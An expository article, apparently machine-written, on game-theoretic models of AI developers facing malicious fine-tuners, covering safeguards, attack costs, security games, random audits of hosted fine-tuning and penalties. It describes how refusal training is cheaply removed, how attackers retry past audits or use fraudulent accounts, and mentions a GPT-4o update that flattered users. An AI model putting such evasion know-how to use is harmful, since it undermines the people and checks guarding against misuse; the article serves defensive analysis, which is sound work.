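# Game-theoretic models of AI developers and malicious fine-tuners

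## The developer, the attacker and the order of moves

Game-theoretic models of malicious fine-tuning describe a contest between an organisation that trains an AI model (the developer) and people who would retrain that model for harmful ends (the attackers). The developer chooses its protections first. The attackers see some or all of these protections, then decide whether retraining is worth the money and effort. Such models help a developer decide how much to spend on protection, and on which kinds, when attackers will adapt to its choices.

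### Weights, fine-tuning and two forms of access

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers over trillions of words of text. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller set of examples. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own discharge letters so that new drafts follow the hospital's style. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training, which has already given the model most of its knowledge.

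A malicious fine-tuner may use the same procedure to remove a model's tendency to decline harmful requests, to add harmful skills it lacks, or both. In OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), the company's researchers tested how far such retraining can go by acting as the attacker against their own model, gpt-oss, to judge the risk of publishing its weights. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on hacking exercises. The retrained model still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its own "High" capability level for biological risk.

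What an attacker can do depends on the form of access. Open weights are parameters that anyone can download, run and change. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a developer cannot undo their publication, but can still open a closed model later. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, learned from outside evaluators that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and went back to the old one. It cannot do this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

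In the other form, hosted fine-tuning, a customer uploads examples, the developer runs the training on its own machines, and the customer uses the resulting model without holding the weights. The developer can therefore read the data, test the result and close the account, but the service can still be misused. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning service, though it describes such removal as far cheaper when the weights are public. In May 2026 OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and existing customers can run training jobs until January 2027. Google and Amazon still offered managed fine-tuning of closed models after that announcement, according to the software company Tessl.

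### The main safeguards

A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder. Six come up repeatedly in the literature:

- Refusal training: the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests.
- Filtered training data: the developer removes dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it.
- Tamper-resistant training: the developer trains the model in a way that makes later retraining for harm slow or expensive.
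- Audits of fine-tuning jobs: the developer inspects customers' data, or the models that result, for signs of misuse.
- Identity checks: the developer finds out who a customer is before granting access.
- Staged release: the developer widens access step by step and watches what happens at each step.

Audits and identity checks depend on the developer controlling access, so they stop working once the weights are released. Refusal training remains in the released model, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that it is often easy to reverse. Filtering the training data looks more durable, because retraining cannot simply reactivate a capability that the model never acquired. However, Tse and colleagues note that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user provides.

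Most of the benefit of staged release comes before the weights are published. The Chinese developer Z.ai first gave its model GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in controlled settings, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported, and published the full weights only after further safety evaluations. The American developer Thinking Machines describes its own release policy in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which lists monitored access, hosted fine-tuning and vetting defenders as possible steps before publication.

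Casper and colleagues hold that an attacker with enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most hope to make the work sufficiently onerous. An economic model suits the problem because, on this view, safeguards increase the effort and resources an attack requires.

### A timeline of the game

The basic game has four steps.

1. The developer picks a safeguard, of strength *s*, and a form of release.
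2. The attacker observes whatever the release exposes.
3. The attacker retrains this model, turns to another model or method, or gives up.
4. Harm follows, or it does not.

Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market in which one firm sets its output and the others respond. To solve it, one works out the attacker's best response to each safeguard the developer might choose, then picks the safeguard that leaves the developer best off given that response.

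Security researchers have long used this structure with the defender moving first, and several groups have recently applied it to AI. Kim and Choo (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose it as a general framework, with uses ranging from audits of training data to reviews before deployment. In Majumdar and Chavan (2026), *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, a defender first invests in finding and repairing weaknesses, and an attacker then decides how hard to search for one. In Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), *The Oracle's Gambit*, an AI laboratory moves first by committing to a release schedule, which determines how capable the defenders and attackers of ordinary software will be in the contest that follows. None of the three is specifically a model of fine-tuning, but they share its order of moves.

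Step 2 differs between the two forms of access. Someone who has downloaded the weights can test the safeguard in private, as often as they can afford, before deciding whether to continue. A customer of a hosted service sees the terms, the price and the identity check but has to guess how often the developer inspects fine-tuning jobs.

The forms of release also differ in commitment. A leader gains from moving first only if it cannot quietly change its choice afterwards. Publishing weights makes the choice permanent, so the safeguard stays as it was on the day of release while attack methods improve. A hosted service can tighten its checks after every incident, so a single-round game describes it less accurately.

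### What the attacker has to spend

An attacker has limited compute, data and skill. Compute is the processing time needed to retrain the model and then run it. Data means the examples that teach the model the unwanted behaviour. Skill covers everything from setting up a training run to noticing that it has failed.

Tse and colleagues sort attackers into four tiers by these resources. Ordinary users don't change weights and rely on tools others have published. Skilled developers can fine-tune on a single machine with public software. Professional teams can retrain a whole model and build systems around it. Well-resourced actors have money, private data and expertise comparable to a developer's own. The lower tiers face a barrier with the largest open models because even running one takes substantial hardware.

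The boundaries between the tiers are blurry, however, because an attacker can buy or borrow most of what he lacks. Anyone can rent compute. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, security researcher Joshua Saxe predicts a black market in access to open models that someone else runs, which would provide both compute and skill. A lack of data may not delay an attacker for long either, since existing models can generate training examples. Underground marketplaces already sell ready-made AI tools that reduce the skill an attack requires, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

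The simplest form of borrowing is to download a copy that somebody else has altered. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that, in July 2026, the model platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safety restrictions removed. Many of the people who make or use such copies intend no harm, and removing refusals does not by itself add new abilities. But once one capable person has retrained a model and shared it, any attacker who only wants a model that won't refuse can download that copy instead of retraining one.

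### Notation

A few symbols are enough to state the problem.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *s* | Strength of the safeguard that the developer chooses |
| *c(s)* | Attack cost: the least an attacker must spend on compute, data and skill to reach a stated level of harmful capability |
| *B* | Attacker budget: the most that a given attacker can or will spend |
| *V* | Value to the attacker of having that capability |
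| *H* | Harm to everyone else if the attacker succeeds |
| *k(s)* | Cost of the safeguard: the developer's own spending plus what legitimate users lose |

If we ignore other models, an attacker goes ahead when the attack is within his budget, *c(s)* ≤ *B*, and he gains by it, *c(s)* < *V*. An attacker who would exactly break even stays away, under the tie-breaking rule of the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The deterrence threshold is the level of *s* at which staying away becomes his best choice. If another model would serve him nearly as well, he compares his gain from attacking this one, *V* − *c(s)*, with his gain from the other.

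Attack cost can be treated as a single sum of money only to the extent that money can buy all three inputs. A rich attacker who can't find anyone to do the work has a large *B* but still cannot attack. *V* is net of the cost of using the model afterwards, which can be very low. AISI estimated that one long attempt at breaking into a simulated company network cost about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

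The model also needs to separate the attacker's gain, *V*, from the harm he causes, *H*. Landolt and colleagues assume a zero-sum contest, in which the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. They defend this as an upper bound on harm, since a real attacker would weigh his own costs and attack less. For fine-tuning, that assumption would hide how much the gain and the harm can differ. A fraudster may take a few thousand dollars and do damage worth many times that, but he decides whether to attack based on what he expects to take.

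The last symbol, *k(s)*, is easy to underestimate because much of it never appears in the developer's accounts. Casper and colleagues report that safeguards that withstand repeated retraining tend to reduce a model's general knowledge and fluency considerably. They also describe a data filter that used less than 1% of the compute of the training run it protected but removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones. How much this hurts the model is unsettled, since Tse and colleagues cite studies in which filtering did not reduce performance on unrelated tasks. An audit turns away some honest customers. A staged release delays access for everyone, and withholding the weights altogether deprives users of a model that they could run privately and that no provider could change or withdraw.

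### When the next unit of safeguard pays

Let *p(s)* be the probability that the harm happens, whether through this model or through another one that the attacker turns to instead. Expected harm is then *p(s)* × *H*. Moving from a safeguard *s* to a stronger one *s′* is worthwhile when

*H* × [*p(s)* − *p(s′)*] > *k(s′)* − *k(s)*.

The left side is the marginal prevented misuse, which is the harm that the extra protection is expected to prevent. The right side is the cost of that protection. Attack cost affects the inequality only through *p*, which changes only when some attacker makes a different decision.

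In an example with invented figures, an attacker has a budget of $10,000, values the capability at $50,000, has no other model to use, and would do $2 million of harm. With refusal training alone, the attack costs him $200. The developer spends $300,000 on tamper-resistant training, including the loss to users, which raises the attack cost to $6,000. The attacker can still afford this, so the spending prevents no harm. If the developer spends another $200,000 and raises the attack cost to $12,000, the attacker can no longer afford it, and the $500,000 spent on safeguards prevents $2 million of harm.

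If the attacker has a budget of $1 million but values the capability at only $5,000, the first upgrade stops him and the second is wasted.

The same improvement in tamper resistance can therefore be worthless or decisive, depending on the attacker. The first case also shows the risk of judging each step alone. The first $300,000 does not satisfy the inequality, but the second step could not have worked without it, so a developer who looked only one step ahead would have stopped at refusal training.

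Real attack costs are often near the bottom of this range. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an early open model, for under $200 of computing. Tamper resistance has improved since, but Casper and colleagues observe that even when a model withstands thousands of steps of retraining, running those steps may take minutes and cost "tens of dollars". They leave open whether the need for suitable training data is a serious further obstacle. If it is not, a safeguard could multiply the cost of an attack several times and every attacker could still afford it.

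## What Stackelberg security games prove, and what changes when weights are published

The best-developed theory of a defender who moves first comes from work on guarding physical places. In 2007 Los Angeles International Airport began using a program that randomises the checkpoints on its approach roads. The US Federal Air Marshal Service has used a similar program since 2009 to assign marshals to flights, and the US Coast Guard plans patrols this way in Boston, New York and other ports (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, *Stackelberg Security Games*, 2018). Each has too few guards to cover every target and faces attackers who can watch the guards before striking. Much of the defender's advantage in such games comes from randomness that the attacker cannot predict, and a developer gives up most of that advantage by publishing a model's weights.

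### The formal game

A security game has a set of targets, a defender with too few guards to protect them all, and an attacker who strikes one target. The defender commits to a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each possible allocation of guards. The attacker learns these probabilities but not which allocation the defender has drawn for the day. He can use them to calculate the coverage probability *x(t)*, the chance that target *t* has a guard when he arrives.

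Each target has four payoffs. The defender receives *D₁(t)* if the attacker strikes target *t* while it has a guard and *D₀(t)* if it has none. The attacker receives *A₁(t)* and *A₀(t)* in the same two cases. A guard always helps the defender (*D₁* > *D₀*) and hurts the attacker (*A₁* < *A₀*), but one side's loss need not equal the other's gain. An attack on target *t* therefore has these expected payoffs:

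Defender: *D(t)* = *x(t)* × *D₁(t)* + [1 − *x(t)*] × *D₀(t)*

Attacker: *A(t)* = *x(t)* × *A₁(t)* + [1 − *x(t)*] × *A₀(t)*

A strong Stackelberg equilibrium meets three conditions:

1. The attacker strikes a target with the highest *A(t)*.
2. If several targets tie, he strikes the one among them that is best for the defender.
3. No other mixed strategy would leave the defender better off, given that the attacker responds in this way.

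Sinha and colleagues give an example with four targets and two guards.

| Target | Defender, guard / no guard | Attacker, guard / no guard | Coverage in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / −1 | −1 / 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | −1 / −2 | −4 / 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0 / −3 | −4 / 4 | 1/2 |
| 4 | −2 / −10 | −5 / 10 | 2/3 |

With this coverage the attacker expects exactly zero from every target. He strikes target 1 under the second condition, and the defender loses 0.5 on average. If he struck target 4 instead, the defender would lose about 4.7. The usual justification for the tie-breaking rule is that the defender can get the attacker to choose the target it prefers with almost no extra loss. If the defender lowers the coverage of target 1 from 50% to 49%, the attacker expects 0.02 there and strictly prefers it, and the defender loses 0.51.

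This margin is thin enough that an attacker who misjudges his payoffs by a few hundredths may still go for target 4. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved that this fragility is normal when the leader's best commitment is random. For almost all payoffs, the follower then has another response that is just as good for him and worse for the leader. If the best commitment is a single fixed action (a pure strategy), the follower almost always has only one best response.

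### What commitment is worth

In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2011), Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues asked what a defender should do when it doesn't know whether the attacker has been watching. If the attacker hasn't, the two sides in effect move simultaneously, and the standard prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could gain by changing only its own.

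A leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium. The leader could commit to its strategy from that equilibrium, and the follower would then choose a best response to it. Since the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader gets at least its Nash payoff, and some other commitment may yield more.

A Stackelberg strategy that does better on average might still be a mistake if the attacker can't observe it. A guard often covers several targets in a fixed bundle, which Korzhyk and colleagues call a schedule. They found that if the attacker strikes only one target and any subset of a schedule is also a schedule, so that a guard may skip some targets, then the defender's Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy. The defender can then safely commit to it without finding out what the attacker knows. Airport checkpoints satisfy the subset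 condition, but air marshals don't, because a marshal who flies out must also fly back. Even without that condition, the two strategies generally conflicted in fewer than 6% of the random games the researchers generated with ten targets and a single attack.

Conflicts became much more common when the attacker could strike several targets at once. In one example, a defender has one guard for three targets, and the attacker strikes two. The defender loses 11 if target 1 is attacked without a guard and 10 if it is attacked with one. For each of the other targets, the loss is 3 without a guard and zero with one. If the attacker is watching, the defender should guard target 1 two-thirds of the time. The guard would barely reduce the damage from an attack there, but it leads the attacker to strike the other two targets instead, and the expected loss is 5. If the attacker isn't watching, guarding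 target 1 doesn't change where the attacker strikes, so the Nash strategy leaves it unguarded, and the expected loss is 12.5.

Malicious fine-tuning resembles this harder case, because one round of retraining can remove a model's refusals and enable many harmful uses at once. A safeguard that works mainly by deterring attackers, rather than by limiting what a successful attack achieves, does little unless attackers know about it.

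### Seeing the strategy and seeing the draw

A two-by-two game from the same paper shows separately what the leader gains by committing and by randomising. The leader chooses *a* or *b*, and the follower chooses *c* or *d*. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| *b* | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both move at once, *a* is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays *c*, so the leader gets 1.

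If the leader can commit to *b*, the follower prefers *d* and the leader gets 2. Conitzer (2016) points out in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that an announcement alone would not achieve this. Once the follower had settled on *d*, the leader would gain by switching to *a*, so the follower would not believe the announcement.

If the leader commits to playing *a* with probability *q* and *b* otherwise, the follower expects *q* from *c* and 1 − *q* from *d*, so he plays *d* as long as *q* is at most one half. In that range, the leader's expected payoff is 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*, which is highest at *q* = 1/2, where it equals 2.5.

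All of this assumes that the follower knows *q* but not which action the leader has drawn. If he sees the action before he moves, he answers *a* with *c*, which gives the leader 1, and *b* with *d*, which gives the leader 2. The leader's expected payoff becomes *q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 − *q*. The even mix now yields 1.5, and the leader does best by always playing *b*, which yields 2.

The same holds in every game of this form. When the follower sees which action was drawn, the leader's expected payoff is an average of the payoffs from each fixed action, so it can't exceed the best of them. The leader also loses the guarantee of doing at least as well as in a Nash equilibrium. In Conitzer's example of rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits to an even mix of the three moves is no worse off for committing, but one who visibly commits to rock loses every round.

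### Published weights reveal the draw

Suppose a developer has several kinds of tamper-resistant training and picks one at random. This is a mixed strategy until the weights are released, after which every attacker has a copy of the resulting model and can test it for as long as they like.

Airport security is different because the police randomize their patrols again the next morning. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) models a follower who sees a finite number of the leader's past draws, estimates the probabilities behind them, and responds to that estimate. Someone who has downloaded a model doesn't need to make such an estimate, because he can test the same copy he will attack.

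According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, flaws in a closed model are harder to find just by running it, because the provider controls and monitors its use. The report also warns that attackers may use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A developer that protects an open model and a closed model with the same method may therefore expose the closed one by publishing the open one.

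In the two-by-two game, publishing the weights corresponds to a drop in the developer's payoff from 2.5 to 2. The developer still benefits from committing to a strategy but loses the extra benefit of randomising.

A visible commitment helps when the possible safeguards differ in strength, because an attacker who can see that *c(s)* exceeds his budget will not start. If the safeguards are about equally strong but each has its own matching attack, the game is closer to rock-paper-scissors, and showing the choice tells the attacker which attack to use.

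### What attackers still cannot see

An attacker who has the weights may still not know which material the developer filtered out or which form of tamper-resistant training it used. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) shows that such secrecy can serve a defender better than commitment. In its example, a police station has three districts to protect, with one patrol or two depending on the day. On a two-patrol day it can show both patrols, or disguise one so that the attacker cannot tell which kind of day it is. When the attacker's gain is exactly the station's loss, showing both patrols gives the station a payoff of −1.5 and hiding one gives it 0. If one payoff is changed so that the station gains 8 by catching an attacker in the least valuable district, showing both patrols gives it 0.5, because the attacker goes to that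 district, while hiding one still gives it 0.

The attacker in this example strikes once and learns too late that he guessed wrong, whereas a malicious fine-tuner working on his own machine can try again. Suppose the developer has secretly chosen one of ten equally likely safeguards, each defeated by a different attack that costs $200. An attacker who works through the list needs 5.5 attempts on average, so secrecy raises his expected cost from $200 to $1,100. That increase would stop very few attackers, and it lasts only until one of them publishes what he found. Secrecy about training therefore adds only a modest, temporary amount to *c(s)*.

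People who have the weights may still not know the easiest way to break the safeguard, so its strength remains uncertain. Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing of such attacks computationally prohibitive, and they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. First estimates also tend to overstate how well a defence works. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing safeguards against retraining and other tampering, cites a comparison in which developers of defences often reported resistance to thousands of training steps or more, while outside testers put the state of the art at several hundred.

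On the day of release, then, neither side may know *c(s)*. This helps the developer much less than a secret draw would. The police know where their patrols are and can exploit the attacker's ignorance, but a developer may have overestimated its safeguard without knowing it. Attackers can keep testing the same copy for years, so they will usually be the ones who discover the error.

Decoys are a more serious exception. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) trained models to behave normally as released but to give fluent, wrong answers to dangerous requests once someone had removed their refusals. Training simulates the attack and rewards the false answers only in the attacked state. In a harmless trial, a model produced a marker phrase in 0.55% of its responses before the attack and 99.98% after it.

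He applied the method to eight models, using requests about chemical and biological hazards, and seven met the criteria he had set in advance. In those seven, 51% to 90% of answers after the attack contained a flaw that another model judged would make the procedure fail. This was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in attacked models without the defence. His main tests edited the weights directly instead of retraining the models, but the effect also persisted in case studies that used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

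In this case the attacker can see every weight in the model but doesn't know which of its answers are true. In the notation of the basic game, decoys lower *V*, because a source that is often wrong is worth less, and raise *c(s)*, because the attacker has to check what he gets. The size of both effects depends on how well he can check the answers. Russinovich sampled one of the protected models 64 times per request, combined the answers, and recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the requests. With a perfect checker to confirm each element, the figure rose to 41.7%. The defence fails altogether if an unprotected version of the same model is public. It is also unclear whether a wrong answer might itself be dangerous.

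Decoys alone don't restore the value of randomising, since a developer that puts them in every model is playing a pure strategy. They could if attackers couldn't tell which models contained them. A developer might then protect only some of its models and leave attackers unsure about the rest. Russinovich's results are only partly encouraging, because probes of a model's internals could filter out false answers, though only by discarding many others too.

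In the remaining case, the attacker sees only part of the draw. In *Security Games with Information Leakage*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015) worked out a game with four targets and two guards in which the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. An attack on target 1 or 2 gives the defender 1 if the target is guarded and −2 if it isn't. For target 3 or 4, the payoffs are 2 and −1 respectively. If the attacker sees nothing of the draw, the defender does best to guard each of the first two targets with probability two-thirds and each of the others with probability one-third, and its expected payoff is 0.

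Suppose the attacker can check whether target 1 has a guard. The defender can achieve the same coverage by guarding targets 1 and 2 together two-thirds of the time, and 3 and 4 together otherwise. The attacker's check then reveals which pair is guarded. If he sees a guard at target 1, he strikes target 3 or 4, and if he sees none, he strikes target 1. The defender's expected payoff falls to −4/3.

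The defender's best plan against such an attacker is to always keep one guard on target 1 and move the second at random among the other three, for a payoff of −1/3. The attacker then learns nothing from his glance. If the attacker could see all four targets, the defender would do best to guard targets 1 and 2 every time, for a payoff of −1.

| What the attacker sees of the draw | Defender's best payoff |
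|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Target 1 | −1/3 |
| All four targets | −1 |

The optimal defence in this game fixes whatever the attacker can inspect and randomises the rest. Publishing weights leaves the developer little to randomise, though this includes whether individual answers are true and, for a while, the details of training. Attackers can test the safeguard's strength and its coverage of different harms, so the developer should choose the best single option for these rather than randomise. The basic game, in which the developer picks one value of *s*, therefore suits open weights.

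### Security games for AI oversight

Kim and Choo, with Tzeh Yuan Neoh and Milind Tambe, propose security games for three kinds of oversight. In the first, an auditor decides which human feedback to recheck before a model learns from it, knowing that some contributors may be trying to corrupt the model. In the second, an evaluator divides reviewers among fields such as coding, medicine and law, which differ in how often failures occur and how much harm they do. In the third, a company with several models decides which model should handle each task.

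They present a research programme, with no solved model or experiment so far, and acknowledge several obstacles. The payoffs are hard to estimate because they depend on how much harm a given piece of corrupted data or a missed flaw would cause. Attackers will see only part of a randomised audit. The standard game also assumes a very strong attacker, who learns the defender's probabilities and responds perfectly. Unlike an airport, a language model has no fixed list of targets, since people can put it to new uses at any time.

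Kim and Choo defend the strong attacker as a conservative assumption because a policy that works under partial leakage should also work under milder conditions. This is reasonable for hosted services but not conservative enough for open weights, because the standard game still assumes that attackers can't see the result of the defender's random draw. Their evaluation plan randomises which fields the reviewers test, which would help if attackers had to pick a field before they saw the model. But once attackers have the weights, they can try every field and use whichever one the reviewers missed.

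The other assumptions of a security game also fit the two forms of access unequally.

| Assumption | Open weights | Hosted fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The defender commits before the attack | Yes, permanently | Partly: the developer can change its checks at any time |
| The attacker cannot see the draw | Mostly no: he holds the copy he will attack | Yes, unless word of the checks leaks |
| The defender has scarce guards to share out | Only before release: afterwards every copy has the same safeguards | Yes: reviewers have limited time |
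| One attack hits one target | No: one round of retraining can open many harmful uses | No, for the same reason |
| Striking a guarded target brings a penalty | No: a failed attempt costs only what he spent on it | Yes: he may lose his account and reveal who he is |

The strong-attacker assumption is more realistic for open weights than it first appears, because even an unskilled attacker can download a copy that an expert has retrained. (Attackers who differ in budget or make mistakes need a model of their own.)

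Under both forms of access, the developer has to estimate the malicious fine-tuner's payoffs, but not the reverse. Korzhyk and colleagues note that a leader must know the follower's payoffs to choose its commitment, whereas the follower only has to see the commitment and respond. The developer therefore needs figures for *V* and *B*, which attackers have good reason to hide, and for *c(s)*, which it can measure by attacking its own model.

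Hosted fine-tuning is the case most like the airport. The developer can closely inspect only some of the jobs that keep arriving, and a customer who uploads harmful data does not know whether his job will be inspected. Strictly speaking, the customer moves before the developer inspects, as Kim and Choo observe of people who corrupt feedback data. The developer is still the leader as long as it decides how often to inspect and commits to that policy in advance.

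## Random audits of hosted fine-tuning

A developer that keeps the weights can intervene at several points in a fine-tuning job. Before training, it can inspect the customer's data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic check for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, which stops the job if the data exceed a set severity. After training, the developer can test the model before the customer can use it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories of harm, each with its own pass mark, and OpenAI blocks any model that falls below the mark in any category.

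After fine-tuning, the developer can still monitor requests, withdraw the model, ban the customer or change the rules. OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to newcomers in May 2026 and, in July, to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Customers' fine-tuned models also stop working when OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI does not present these changes as responses to misuse, but a developer could use the same powers to combat misuse.

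### The audit rate that deters

Suppose the developer audits a random fraction *p* of jobs, and an audit recognises a harmful job with probability *d*, the detection rate. The attacker gains *G* if the developer misses his job and loses *L* if the developer catches it. In the notation of the basic game, *G* is *V* − *c(s)*, the value of the capability minus what he spent to get it, and *L* is *c(s)* plus any penalty.

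The developer catches a harmful job with probability *pd*, so the attacker expects

(1 − *pd*) × *G* − *pd* × *L*.

He stays away if this is zero or less (at exactly zero, by the tie-breaking rule of the strong Stackelberg equilibrium). Solving for *p* gives the audit rate that deters him:

*p* ≥ *G* / [*d* × (*G* + *L*)].

Suppose an attacker would gain $5,000 and audits recognise 90% of harmful jobs. To deter him, the developer has to audit about 93% of jobs if the attacker loses only $1,000 when caught, but 22% is enough if he loses $20,000.

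No audit rate is high enough to deter an attacker when *d* is less than *G*/(*G* + *L*), because the formula then gives a *p* above 1. For the attacker who risks $1,000, that threshold is 83%. If audits recognised only 80% of harmful jobs, he would still expect to make $200 even if the developer audited every job. The developer would then need better detection or a larger penalty, since *L* has to be at least *G* × (1 − *d*)/*d*. If an attacker has nothing to lose, the developer can deter him only by auditing every job and recognising every harmful one.

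Audits below the deterrence threshold still stop the jobs they catch, but this helps little if the attacker can try again. His odds are the same on each attempt, so if the first was worth making, the next is too. If the developer audits 80% of jobs, with *d* at 90% and *L* at $1,000, it catches 72% of harmful jobs. A persistent attacker still gets through after 3.6 attempts on average and ends up about $2,400 ahead.

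### Two classes of job

Attackers gain more from some kinds of fine-tuning than others, so a developer with few reviewers has to decide where to use them. Suppose a successful attack is worth 10 to the attacker in one class of job and 4 in another. An attacker caught in either class loses 2, and auditing a harmful job always exposes it. The developer has one unit of coverage, which can be used to audit every job in one class or split between the two.

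If the developer audits a share *x* of the high-gain class, an attacker's expected payoff is 10 − 12*x* in that class and 4 − 6(1 − *x*) in the other. The developer minimizes the attacker's best expected payoff by setting *x* = 2/3, which makes the two equal.

| High-gain jobs audited | Low-gain jobs audited | Attacker's payoff, high-gain | Attacker's payoff, low-gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | −2 | 4 |
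| 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

By this measure, putting every reviewer on the more dangerous class is no better for the developer than splitting them evenly, because the attacker can get 4 either way. The equilibrium split of 2/3 and 1/3 cuts his payoff to 2, but he still attacks. Deterring him from both classes takes 1.5 units of coverage, divided as in the last row. Alternatively, the developer could deter him with one unit by raising the loss from 2 to about 6.3.

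Real reviewers are not fully interchangeable. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) models inspectors who can each audit only certain targets because they lack the expertise or authority for the rest. A reviewer who can spot a dangerous chemistry dataset may be little help with malicious software, so the developer may be unable to allocate audits according to the formula.

The workload also grows with the number of customers, because every additional fine-tuning job needs its own chance of an audit. Guarding an airport, by contrast, takes the same effort however many people are thinking of attacking it. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies one auditor facing many different agents. It drops the assumption that indifferent agents do what the auditor prefers, and looks for a policy that performs well even in the worst equilibrium. An audit rate set exactly at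 the threshold needs the same caution, because a malicious customer is then indifferent and may still attack.

### When the penalty is also a choice

So far *L* has been fixed, but a developer can partly choose it. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) adds this choice to the standard security game. Its example is a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patients' records without good reason. The hospital chooses how often to audit each kind of access and sets a punishment rate *x* between 0 and 1. An employee loses *x* only if an audit catches him. The hospital loses *ax*, where *a* is a positive constant, even if it catches no one, because harsh punishment creates a fearful workplace and lowers productivity.

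The idea goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 analysed law enforcement as a balance between the harm from crime and the costs of detecting and punishing it. If punishment cost nothing, the best policy would simply be to set the highest penalty available and audit rarely.

A fine-tuning service faces a similar trade-off. In an example with invented figures, auditing every job would cost the developer $90,000 a month, and each additional $1,000 of penalty drives away honest business worth $5,000 a month. The attacker again gains $5,000, and *d* is 90%. Each row below shows an audit rate and a penalty that together are just enough to deter him.

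| Penalty, *L* | Audit rate needed | Cost of audits | Lost business | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 93% | $83,000 | $5,000 | $88,000 |
| $5,000 | 56% | $50,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| $20,000 | 22% | $20,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 |

The middle row deters this attacker with the least loss to the defender. The problem is harder to solve with several kinds of target, because the defender's payoff can rise and fall more than once as the penalty increases. Blocki and colleagues' main result is an algorithm that approximates the best combination as closely as desired in a reasonable time.

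As in other security games, the attacker knows the audit policy. When deterrence works, audits find nothing, and the developer is tempted to save money by doing fewer of them. Attackers who suspect this will try again. A fine-tuning service therefore has a reason to publish its audit rate and let an outsider verify it, since this makes its commitment to keep auditing more believable.

### Cheap accounts, identity checks and deposits

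The most obvious penalty is a ban, but it costs the attacker only the price of a new account. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found that the text-message verification needed to open a fake account on an online platform cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom over the year to July 2025.

Suppose an attacker would gain $5,000 from a harmful job that goes undetected and lose only $0.26 if caught. Even a developer that audited every job could deter him only by missing fewer than one harmful job in 19,000. On a paid service, the attacker could also lose the training fee, which could count towards *L*. However, Microsoft does not charge for a job that fails its safety checks. This is fair to honest customers, but it also means that an attacker whose job fails the checks does not lose the fee.

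Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models and train their own models on them. The companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. They were not using a fine-tuning service, but a malicious fine-tuner could buy accounts the same way.

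An identity check ties the ban to a person or company. The attacker then loses all his future access and may be questioned by the police. To return, he needs another identity, whose price adds to *L*. The Cambridge researchers found much higher verification prices in Japan ($4.93) and Australia ($3.24), which they attributed to the cost of SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID. Even these prices are tiny compared with a gain of $5,000, so checking a phone number is not enough. Anthropic responded to the campaigns by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudulent customers had used most.

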